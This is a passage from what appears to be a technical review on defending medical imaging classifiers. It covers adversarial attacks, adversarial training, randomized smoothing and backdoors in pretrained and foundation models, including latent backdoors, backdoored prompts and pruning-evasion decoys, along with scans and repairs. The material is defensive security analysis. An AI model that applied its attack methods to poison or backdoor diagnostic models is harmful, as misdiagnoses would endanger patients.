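| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 12.7% | 73.8% |

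They concluded that the design of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from vision transformers, makes it easier to defend, and that networks built for speed are hard to defend. The ConvNeXt result is impressive, but something went wrong with several of the others. After adversarial training, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 had AUROCs of 0.452 and 0.393 on clean photographs, which is worse than guessing. ResNet50 also classified 82.7% of photographs correctly after a one-step attack, but only 60.2% of clean ones.

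A possible cause is batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales the network's features using averages recorded during training. If the network was trained only on altered images, those averages may not fit clean images. ConvNeXt uses a different kind of normalisation that records no averages, while the other four networks all use batch normalisation. The difference in results may therefore be due more to one type of layer than to overall design. The comparison also includes only one training run per network.

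Evidence on whether larger networks withstand attacks better is mixed. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a simple five-layer network with larger ones on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal cross-sections. Without any defence, the small network kept 88.4% accuracy on X-rays under a PGD attack that reduced ResNet50 to 0.8%, although both scored about 96–97% on clean images. These figures come from the perturbation budget at which the networks differed most.

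After adversarial training, the eight-layer ResNet was more accurate under attack than the 50-layer one on X-rays (82.1% versus 61.1%) and skin images (82.4% versus 74.9%). On the retinal cross-sections, the 50-layer network was more accurate both under attack (68.0% versus 47.3%) and on clean images (by about ten points). In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a wide network likewise had higher clean and robust accuracy than a lightweight one. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that, after adversarial training, the network with the best clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. Most of these results fit that rule, but MobileNetV2 is a clear exception. For a team that cannot do adversarial training, Rodriguez and colleagues recommend the smallest network that is accurate enough.

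In 2022, vision transformers seemed robust even without special training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ResNet and a transformer to tell three types of kidney cancer apart, and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. On unaltered images, the ResNet had an AUROC of 0.960 and the transformer 0.958. Under the strongest of their main attacks, the ResNet fell to 0.429 and the transformer to 0.827. They recommended transformers for large-scale use of AI in pathology.

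That attack had a budget of 0.0015, less than half of one brightness step. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole steps, so saving the altered image would remove the attack by rounding. Only someone who controlled the numbers inside the AI server could use it. At a budget of 0.1, PGD changed the answer on 64% of image tiles for the ResNet and 61% for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. Adversarial training also removed that advantage at 0.0015, where the trained ResNet scored 0.932 and the trained transformer 0.906. On a harder stomach-cancer task, the trained transformer still scored higher, at 0.657 compared with 0.595 for the ResNet.

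### Foundation models

Later work on pathology foundation models, most of which are transformers, gives more reason to doubt that the design protects against attacks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes a single noise pattern that an attacker can add unchanged to any slide image. PGD adjusts the pattern so that one model's features for the altered images differ as much as possible from those for the originals. The attack needs no labels and no knowledge of the diagnostic classifier that a hospital builds on the model.

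On nine kinds of bowel tissue, the pattern cut the accuracy of the model it was optimised on to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also cut the accuracy of two models not used in the optimisation, Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also fooled two convolutional networks in an extended version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. They allowed changes of up to 20 brightness steps, well above the usual 8, though the altered images still looked almost the same as the originals.

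Many hospitals adapt a foundation model by training only a small final layer. Adversarial training of that layer can do little against this attack, because the features have lost most of their information before they reach it, so the developer has to retrain the foundation model itself. Dong and colleagues report three ways to do this for a medical version of CLIP, the picture-and-caption model described earlier. The best, FARE, trains the model to give an altered image the same features that the original model gave the clean one.

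They fine-tuned on one collection of chest X-rays and tested on three others without further training. With FARE, AUROC on the three collections was 0.702, 0.866 and 0.627 for clean images, and 0.541, 0.694 and 0.505 under a 20-step PGD attack. Some robustness carried over to new hospitals' images, but on the hardest collection, which covers 192 diseases, the model performed at about chance level under attack.

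### Attacks that ignore the pixel budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kind of change it was trained on. A limit of 8/255 per pixel does not cover a bright patch that changes a few pixels a lot, or a smooth change in the look of the whole lung. Generative models, which learn what X-rays look like and produce new images, can make such smooth changes.

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) added or swapped clinical findings in radiologists' written reports, such as fluid around the lung, and had an image generator draw a chest X-ray to match each edited report. Seven classifiers failed on an average of 80.1% of the 14,360 resulting images. This figure should be read with caution because most of the images were meant to show a second disease as well, and a classifier passed only if it ranked both diseases at the top. When the edited report described the same disease in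 different terms, the failure rate was 47.3%. Both figures include mistakes the classifiers would have made anyway and any caused by the generator failing to draw what the report described. The method is more useful as a stress test than as a model of an attack on a particular patient, because it generates a new X-ray instead of altering the patient's own.

The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original image. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, compresses the patient's X-ray, adds noise and rebuilds it. A text prompt guides the rebuilding, and the attacker uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the meaning of one invented word in the prompt until the classifier misdiagnoses the rebuilt X-ray.

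For one classifier covering many diseases, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.799 to 0.444. Adversarial training with 75% altered images raised it only to 0.536, while the same training raised AUROC under PGD from 0.496 to 0.599. Part of the original drop may come from rebuilding the images, which loses detail even without an attack. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a one-disease task but for only 73.8% in the many-disease task. The attack may have changed the visible signs of disease in the remaining images, so a classifier that changed its answer for these images was not necessarily wrong.

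A developer could add such images to the training set, but an attacker could then use another generator. Pal and colleagues recommend keeping a human reader involved, and their results support this because their clinician's readings stayed steady on most images.

### The cost in missed cases

Clean accuracy is too coarse to measure how adversarial training harms patients. The skin experiment allows a better estimate. Neethunath and colleagues do not report sensitivity, but it can be calculated from their accuracy and F1 score. Their test set had 660 photographs, about 300 of them malignant. ConvNeXt detected 279 of the cancers after ordinary training and 262 after adversarial training. Its sensitivity fell from 93.0% to 87.3%, and its specificity from 83.3% to 78.1%.

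Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people and 1% have skin cancer. The number of extra missed cancers is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (0.930-0.873) \approx 5.7$$

The robust classifier misses about 13 of the 100 cancers, compared with 7 for the ordinary one, and raises about 520 more false alarms. Because the difference is based on only 17 photographs, the true number of extra missed cancers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10. The clinic could lower the cut-off for a positive result to restore the lost sensitivity, but that would cause still more false alarms.

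Against this stand the cancers that the robust classifier catches when somebody has altered the photograph. Let $\Delta$ be the loss of sensitivity on clean images, $G$ the gain in sensitivity on attacked ones, and $a$ the share of cancer photographs that an attacker alters. Robust training prevents more missed cancers than it causes when

$$a > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta+G}$$

Sensitivity under attack is not available, so this estimate uses the gain in overall robust accuracy instead, which is 61.1 points (from 12.7% to 73.8%). The threshold is then $5.7/(5.7+61.1)$, or about 8.5%, so attackers would have to alter roughly one cancer photograph in twelve before the gain outweighed the loss.

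In a screening clinic where a dermatologist also looks at the photographs, attacks on that scale seem very unlikely, and money would be better spent on securing the files. The answer may differ for an insurer that pays on the classifier's output and receives photographs from clinics that could profit from altering them. Such clinics would mostly want to invent cancers rather than hide them, so the insurer should repeat the calculation with false positives. The threshold also falls quickly as the clean loss shrinks. It would be 0.8% if $\Delta$ were half a point and $G$ stayed the same.

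The most serious losses may not show up in an average, so a developer should calculate $\Delta$ separately for each diagnosis and give more weight to diseases where a late diagnosis does the most harm.

### Can robust training make a better classifier?

Some researchers dispute that making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a drop in accuracy as typical, but in the chest X-ray benchmark above, training at 4/255 raised clean AUROC from 0.710 to 0.736. Dong and colleagues suggest that chest X-rays are so similar that small alterations add useful variety to the training set. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) also reports much greater robustness with no loss of performance on the main task, although that task was to judge CT image quality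 and find faint test objects, not to diagnose patients.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed case for this view in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained with a small perturbation budget (0.005, or about 1.3/255, for the X-rays) and gave clean and altered images separate batch-normalisation layers. With a single shared layer, accuracy dropped on small sets of knee MRI and lung CT scans. With separate layers and 191,027 chest X-rays, they found no significant difference from ordinary training.

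Six radiologists also rated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the model's answer. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease), maps for X-rays averaged 0.57 with ordinary training, 2.20 with adversarial training and 2.69 with the separate layers. The maps for MRI and CT improved too. This fits the linear example, in which robust training removes weight from faint, scattered pixels. However, 2.69 is still a middling score, and the ratings do not show that the maps helped radiologists make better diagnoses.

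The accuracy result also has exceptions. Predictions for pneumonia, present in only 2.4% of the X-rays, were less accurate and less stable under both kinds of adversarial training. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, even the model with separate layers was slightly worse than the ordinary one at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. A hospital would also have to choose which set of layers to use without knowing whether an image is altered. The layers for clean images preserve accuracy, but the developer should test those layers specifically against attacks before calling the model robust. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that separate layers gave their ResNet no more protection than plain adversarial training.

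Another objection comes from Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), who argue in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* that clinics should care more about how often a classifier fails under realistic random changes than about the worst case. They tested a ResNet-18 that recognised nine kinds of bowel tissue with 90.7% accuracy. It was right only 40.2% of the time under random motion blur, and 62.8% and 76.8% of the time under the two brightness changes.

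Blur is a more common problem than PGD attacks, and developers can train classifiers directly to handle this kind of image variation. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes training ten models to ignore differences in scanners and stains. Their average score on an index of this robustness rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their performance on diagnostic tasks also improved. As with scanner noise, however, coping with such variation is poor evidence that a model can resist an attacker, so developers who expect both problems have to train and test for both.

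### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where PGD failed. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee by using a classifier's behaviour under random noise to prove that no small change to an image can alter the classifier's answer.

The software makes many copies of an image $x$, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the commonest answer:

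$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is the underlying classifier, $c$ a possible diagnosis and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. The developer normally trains $f$ on noisy images so that it can cope with them. If the winning answer has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above 0.5, then $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance of

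$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes 2. Distance here means the total size of the change, found by squaring each pixel's change, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

For a 224×224 X-ray with brightness from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, the software first classifies a small batch of noisy copies and identifies "pneumonia" as the likely most common label. It then classifies 1,000 new noisy copies, all as pneumonia. This gives 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.993. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.993)$ is about 2.46, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.46 \approx 0.62$.

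An attacker who spreads a change of 0.62 evenly over all 50,176 pixels can move each by only 0.7 brightness steps. Moving every pixel by 8/255 is a distance of 7.0, more than eleven times the certified radius. No image can have a larger radius with these settings, because all 1,000 copies already received the same label. More noise would extend the radius, but noise of 0.25 already shifts a typical pixel by dozens of brightness steps and could hide a faint nodule. Cutting $\sigma$ to 0.05 preserves more detail but reduces the largest possible radius to 0.12. Each certificate also requires more than 1,000 classifications, which may be acceptable for a single X-ray but less so for a slide cut into thousands of tiles.

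Medical versions are designed to reduce the damage from noise. Dong and colleagues describe MedRDF, which adds noise to copies of the image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and takes a vote among an existing diagnostic model's predictions for the copies. It also gives doctors a confidence score and does not require retraining the diagnostic model.

A certificate proves only that the classifier's answer will not change, so smoothing can certify a missed pneumonia. The proof also covers only changes within the stated radius. A 24×24-pixel patch that changes each pixel by half the brightness range has a size of 12, and an X-ray rebuilt by a diffusion model can easily differ from the original by more than 0.62. A certificate does not rule out a backdoor either, because the trigger may be a larger change than the radius covers. The radius applies to the reduced image that the classifier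 receives, so a developer who wants a guarantee for the original file in the PACS must also work out how shrinking the image changes the size of an attack.

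## Checking a downloaded or finished model for a backdoor

Developers often apply the training methods above to a model that someone else has already trained. A vendor that downloads a pretrained model, or a hospital that buys a finished classifier, seldom receives the training images, so it usually cannot scan them for poison and has to judge the model by its origin, file and behaviour.

### Where the model came from

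Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, consider a model most exposed when it is released. An attacker can download a reputable pretrained model, add a backdoor and upload the result to a public repository such as Hugging Face. A vendor can avoid such copies by getting the file from the original publisher and checking its hash. The publisher should post the hash somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who controls that page can replace both the file and the hash.

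A digital signature is stronger than a hash alone. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the model is clean, because an honest publisher may have trained it on poisoned images. The vendor should also ask which images the publisher used, who labelled them, and which earlier model the training started from. That earlier model needs the same checks. Abbasi and colleagues add that edited weights can survive later training and compression, so the record of the model's history has to cover everyone who has handled it.

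A model includes its network structure as well as its weights, and *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a backdoor that depends on changes to that structure. Developers can reduce this risk by loading downloaded weights into their own trusted copy of the network code.

### Why more training may not help

Further training on clean images does not always overwrite a backdoor. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave six backdoored models one extra pass over clean images, usually a tenth of the original training set. In the four models with a stamp-and-relabel backdoor, the attack success rate stayed between 93% and 96%. In the other two, where the attacker had tuned the trigger to particular neurons, it fell to 10.9% and 0%.

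Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain how a backdoor can survive. A neuron is one of the small calculating units in a network. In many networks it adds up its weighted inputs $r$ and outputs zero if the total is negative:

$$a=\max(0,\;w\cdot r+b)$$

When the total is negative, a slight change to the weights $w$ leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero. If the backdoor uses neurons that output zero on every clean image, training on clean images never changes their weights.

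The amount of training on clean images also affects whether a backdoor survives. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored face-recognition model on clean images until it stopped improving, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Wang and colleagues used the same type of network and source of faces, but a different trigger and only one short pass of training, and their backdoor still worked 95.1% of the time. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether the training removed the backdoor.

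### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger using only the model and some clean images. If a model has a backdoor for the class "normal", one small change should make the model label almost any image "normal". For a class without a backdoor, a change that works on every image should need to be much larger.

1. Choose a class and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer for nearly all the clean images.
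2. Repeat the search for every other class.
3. Check whether one of the patterns is much smaller than the rest.

The search uses a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. For a suspected target class, the software keeps the model's weights fixed and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x L\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta,\;y_{\text{target}}\big)+\lambda\sum_{\text{pixels}} m$$

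The first term is low when the classifier gives the target answer for the altered images. The second is the size of the mask. The software adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern still produces the target answer for more than 99% of the images.

If $s_k$ is the mask size for class $k$, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_k-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. Wang and colleagues suspect a backdoor when a class has an unusually small mask and an index above 2.

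Suppose a skin classifier has seven diagnoses, with mask sizes of 60, 420, 455, 480, 505, 530 and 560. The median is 480 and the MAD is 50. The smallest mask scores $420/74.1\approx5.7$, so the scan flags its class. The next smallest mask scores 0.8.

Wang and colleagues tested this on models that recognised digits, road signs and faces. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The scan identified the right target class each time, though in one face model it also wrongly flagged 23 of 1,283 classes. Scanning the largest models took up to 17 days for 2,622 classes, or about nine minutes per class, so a similar model with 14 diagnoses would take about two hours. The search needs the model's gradients, so a hospital that buys a product without access to them has to ask the vendor to run it.

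The anomaly index cannot flag a backdoor in a two-class model, which is a serious limitation in medicine because many diagnostic classifiers have only two classes. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the index is always $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, however small one mask is. Because this is below the threshold of 2, reporting it as a pass would be meaningless. The developer can instead train several clean models for the same task and compare their mask sizes with those of the suspect model.

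A doctor should also look at any pattern that the backdoor scan flags. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a pattern that makes a model predict a class almost every time, even when that class has no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane. On a chest X-ray, a small pattern for "pneumonia" might resemble a real shadow on the lung. A small corner mark that makes the model label every diseased lung "normal" would be much harder to explain without a backdoor.

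### Triggers that reconstruction misses

Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger covers a small area. In the road-sign model, a white square larger than 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 image brought the score below 2.

A faint trigger spread over the whole image causes the same problem, because the mask size includes every pixel the trigger touches. Blending a pattern into a 224×224 image at 10% strength gives a mask size of about 5,018, compared with only 576 for a solid 24×24 square that is far easier to see. The search may still find a smaller pattern that sets off the same backdoor, but not reliably. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a score of only 1.65 for an invisible trigger on CIFAR-10.

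*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes two other triggers that change each image differently. One uses a network to hide a short string of text in the image as faint noise that differs from image to image. The other warps the image slightly. Even if the warp is always the same, its effect on a pixel depends on the neighboring pixels. Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work for all images, so it cannot represent either trigger exactly.

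An attacker can also limit the backdoor to images of one disease, for example by making the trigger change pneumonia to "normal" without affecting other diagnoses. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit classifier by searching for a trigger separately for each pair of true and target classes. For seven diagnoses, this takes 42 searches instead of seven.

A search that detects a backdoor may still reconstruct a trigger that differs from the attacker's. The usual repair, unlearning, trains the model on clean images that have the reconstructed trigger pasted on but keep their correct labels. In all six models, this cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 6.7% or less. Removing the neurons that responded to the reconstructed trigger was less reliable. In one face model, it cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3%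 of the time. A developer who tested only the reconstructed trigger would wrongly conclude that the repair had mostly worked.

### Pruning, then training on clean images

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The developer runs clean images through the model and records how strongly each neuron in a late layer responds. The developer then removes neurons, starting with those that respond most weakly, until accuracy on clean images falls by a set amount. Training the smaller network on clean images then helps recover the lost accuracy.

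An attacker who expects pruning can prepare for it. Liu and colleagues pruned a clean network, trained the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restored the removed neurons as decoys. A defender who prunes the network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. But the backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary diagnosis, so training on clean images can change the backdoor. The table gives attack success rates for both versions.

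| Task | Attack | No defence | Clean training only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Prepared for pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

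Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The road-sign attack's success rate is harder to reduce because any wrong answer counted as a success.

Fine-pruning did worse in later tests. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly damaged their own road-sign model. In *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), pruning reduced clean accuracy more than it reduced attack success, however many neurons the defender removed. Liu and colleagues also tested only convolutional networks whose neurons can output exactly zero. Neurons in many transformers rarely do, so the explanation may not fully apply to most foundation models.

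In medicine, pruning could also remove neurons that respond only to a rare disease. If the clean images include no cases of that disease, those neurons look as inactive as a backdoor's. The clean set therefore needs examples of every diagnosis, and the developer should check sensitivity for each one after pruning.

These experiments did not involve diagnostic images, so a developer should test both methods locally before relying on them. One way is to plant backdoors with small, faint and warping triggers in copies of a trusted diagnostic model and see which ones each method catches or removes.

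### Backdoors that appear only after adaptation

A pretrained model may carry a backdoor for a diagnosis that is not yet one of its output classes. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, call this a latent backdoor. The attacker collects a few images of the future target class and designs a trigger that gives other images features similar to theirs at a chosen inner layer. The attacker then adjusts the weights to make the match closer, restores the model's original output classes and publishes it. The backdoor becomes active when a developer adds the target class and trains only the layers after the chosen one.

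For example, an attacker could use public X-rays to tie a trigger to the features of healthy lungs. A hospital that later trained the model to classify X-rays as "normal" or "pneumonia" would complete the backdoor, even if its own training images were clean.

Yao and colleagues tried this on digits, road signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 images of the target class. After adaptation, the trigger worked 96.6% to 100% of the time. With one target image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces.

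Neural Cleanse cannot check the published model for a backdoor whose target class is missing from that model. When Yao and colleagues ran it on the adapted face model, the reconstructed trigger looked very different from the real one. *BadEncoder* (2021), which also describes backdoors in pretrained models, reports Neural Cleanse anomaly scores below the detection threshold of 2 for every adapted classifier. Fine-pruning also failed on the face model, because accuracy dropped below 11.5%. Blurring the images cut the attack success rate below 20% only when accuracy fell below 65%.

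Retraining more layers did stop the attack. The attacker had tied the trigger to layer 14 of 16, and retraining any earlier layer as well cut the success rate to zero. This suggests ignoring the publisher's advice about which layers to leave unchanged and retraining as many as the data allow. But retraining more layers lowers accuracy when the dataset is small, and a better-equipped attacker might tie the trigger to an earlier layer.

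### Tests on a medical foundation model

Jin and colleagues attacked MedCLIP, which learns to match chest X-rays with the text of radiology reports. MedCLIP can pair an X-ray with any report that has the same diagnostic label, even one about another patient. This makes better use of scarce data, but one mislabelled image can then be matched with many wrong reports. In their attack, they added triggers and false labels to some images and trained the model to give triggered images unusual features while leaving the features of clean images almost unchanged.

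On a set of COVID-19 X-rays, a white square covering about 2% of the image triggered the backdoor more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was about 79%. On a pneumonia set, a black square triggered it only 63% of the time with one network and 47% with another. A faint trigger made by blending frequencies succeeded more than 99% of the time on both sets. Jin and colleagues give the share of poisoned data as 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% in different places, so the lowest figure is not a safe basis for planning.

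They then tried three defences against the white square on one version of MedCLIP. Bending and shifting the images before classification reduced the attack success rate only from 99.8% to 98.1%. A detector trained on 100 pairs of clean and backdoored classifiers was right 67% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. PatchGuard, which hides suspicious features so that a small patch cannot decide the answer, cut clean accuracy to 36.9% and could guarantee a correct answer for only 8.5% of images.

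### How a shared prompt can carry a backdoor

Like CLIP, models such as MedCLIP can classify an image by choosing the description that fits it best. The software writes a sentence for each possible diagnosis, such as "A histopathology image of" followed by the name of a tissue. The text part of the model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the software compares with the list for the image. Because the wording affects accuracy, prompt learning replaces the opening words with a few lists of numbers and adjusts them using labelled images, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The finished prompt is a tiny file that hospitals can share, but nobody can read it as text.

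Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, showed that such a prompt can carry a backdoor. They imagined a hospital that sends a few labelled images to a service provider and gets a custom prompt back. The dishonest provider adjusts the prompt $p$ and a faint noise pattern $\delta$ together:

$$\min_{p,\;\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{\text{clean}}L(p,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(p,T_\delta(x_j),y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

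The function $T_\delta$ adds the noise, limited to 8/255, and places a 24×24-pixel patch in the bottom-left corner. The two sums serve the same purpose as in ordinary stamping and relabelling, but the attacker adjusts only the prompt and the noise. The prompt makes up about 0.1% of the model's adjustable numbers. On bowel tissue, poisoning 8 of 288 images was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. That is 2.8% of the images, though the paper also gives the rate as 5%.

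A hospital could verify every byte of a foundation model and still install a backdoor hidden in a prompt, so the prompt needs its own signature and record of origin.

*BAPLe++* later extended the work to cases where hospitals use a shared prompt with a different model. The researchers tested two foundation models, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, on three chest X-ray datasets and two others, PLIP and QuiltNet, on three tissue image datasets, with 32 training images per class. They moved each prompt and trigger to the other model of the pair without adjusting them and compared the results with those of an attack made for that model.

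Backdoors made on MedCLIP lost less than 10 percentage points of attack success when transferred to BioMedCLIP, but those made on BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, transfer was about equally strong in both directions but depended on the dataset. It was strongest on DigestPath, a set of digestive-tissue images, where the attack lost almost none of its success but accuracy on clean images fell substantially. A hospital that tested a backdoored prompt like this on its own images would probably reject it as inaccurate, even without suspecting an attack.

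### Repairing a prompt with DePLe

*BAPLe++* also proposes a repair called DePLe. It starts a new prompt, trains it on a small set of clean images and pushes it away from the suspect one:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_p\left[\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\,L(p,x,y)-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\|u_i'-u_i\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $c$ is the number of diagnoses. For diagnosis $i$, $u_i$ is the vector that the model's text encoder produces with the new prompt, and $u_i'$ is the vector it produces with the suspect prompt. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term is subtracted, so the total falls as $u_i$ moves farther from $u_i'$. Each vector has length 1, which limits the squared distance between them to 4 and keeps the second term bounded.

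The researchers compared DePLe with four ways of altering an image before classification, including blur and heavy JPEG compression. The first four columns of results give attack success rates, and the last shows clean accuracy before and after DePLe.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Blur | JPEG | DePLe | Clean accuracy, before → after DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 99.6% | 59.9% | 55.1% | 5.1% | 81.3% → 83.3% |
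| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% | 33.4% | 61.0% → 68.0% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1% | 55.6% | 50.3% | 19.2% | 47.2% → 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 100% | 91.4% | 88.4% | 54.4% | 84.1% → 83.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 79.4% | 30.8% | 63.6% → 57.7% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6% | 82.1% | 83.7% | 42.5% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2% | 66.2% | 55.5% | 21.2% | 87.8% → 94.3% |
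| PLIP, PanNuke | 96.4% | 86.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% | 83.4% → 83.7% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 96.8% | 88.7% | 87.4% | 36.9% | 90.2% → 90.7% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5% | 54.3% | 45.3% | 66.6% | 89.3% → 96.2% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 90.5% | 83.3% | 68.7% | 51.6% | 81.0% → 86.9% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0% | 71.1% | 60.2% | 66.4% | 90.3% → 90.5% |

Averaged over the twelve rows, attack success fell from 96% to 72% with blur, 66% with JPEG compression and 40% with DePLe. DePLe was the best of the three on average, but a trigger that works on four images in ten is still dangerous. JPEG compression beat DePLe on two QuiltNet datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy in most cases, for example from 84.1% to 73.8% for BioMedCLIP on the COVID X-rays. Pixel deflection, another filter, raised attack success on QuiltNet's DigestPath images to 99.1% and cut clean accuracy to 49.2%.

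Some of the attack's remaining "success" may be ordinary error, particularly on RSNA18, where the repaired MedCLIP still got about a third of clean images wrong. The rest may come from the trigger noise itself. The attacker designed it with full knowledge of the frozen image model, which DePLe does not change, so the noise could still distort an image's features under a new prompt, much like the universal noise pattern that fooled pathology models.

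*BAPLe++* gives no attack success rate for a new prompt trained on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from pushing the new prompt away from the old one. That extra step accounted for the gain in clean accuracy on the Kather tissue images. The researchers left adaptive attacks to future work, and an attacker who knew about DePLe could design noise that also works against repaired prompts.

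### Repair, retrain or reject

Because so many triggers escape reconstruction, a clean scan should not outweigh a doubtful origin. The following order is a reasonable rule for a diagnostic model:

1. Reject the file if the publisher is unknown or the signature does not match, whatever the scan finds.
2. If a scan finds a small trigger that doctors cannot explain as a sign of disease, reject the model when a trustworthy substitute exists. An attacker may have planted several triggers. When Wang and colleagues put nine in one model, a single round of scanning and repair removed only one.
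3. If there is no substitute but the hospital or vendor has enough labelled images, train a new model from a trusted starting point. Retraining every layer of the suspect model is the second choice.
4. Repair the model only if neither option is possible. Combine unlearning with fine-pruning, then scan again until no suspicious trigger remains.
5. Discard a suspect prompt and train a new one locally. DePLe needs clean labelled images anyway, so a hospital able to use it can also train a prompt from scratch and compare the two.

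Before using a repaired model, the developer should check that known triggers work no more often than they do on a clean model, and that sensitivity has not fallen for any diagnosis. After repair with DePLe, MedCLIP might pass the first check on COVID X-rays, where triggers still worked 5.1% of the time. BioMedCLIP, at 54.4% on the same X-rays, and QuiltNet, at 66.4% on DigestPath, would almost certainly fail it.

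## Testing a model's resistance to altered images

A model without a backdoor can still misread an altered image, and the robust accuracy its developer reports depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one fixed set of attacks on 49 published models whose designers had reported resistance to altered images. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Most papers on such defences had tested them with PGD or a weaker attack.

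### The procedure

These steps mostly follow *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which gives a checklist for avoiding mistakes that had made weak defences look strong. The paper warns against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item.

1. Fix the threat model and ε before testing. State what the attacker wants (for the pneumonia classifier, a "normal" result for a sick patient), which copy of the image the attacker can alter, and by how much. Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
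2. Choose test patients who contributed nothing to training. Split the data by patient rather than by image, remove duplicates, and measure clean accuracy first.
3. Run PGD with many steps and several random restarts, then double the number of steps. If more images now fool the model, the attack had not finished, so double the steps again.
4. Run AutoAttack, the standard suite that Croce and Hein built.
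5. Run black-box attacks, including one that only queries the model and one prepared on a surrogate.
6. Write an attack for this particular defence and run that too.

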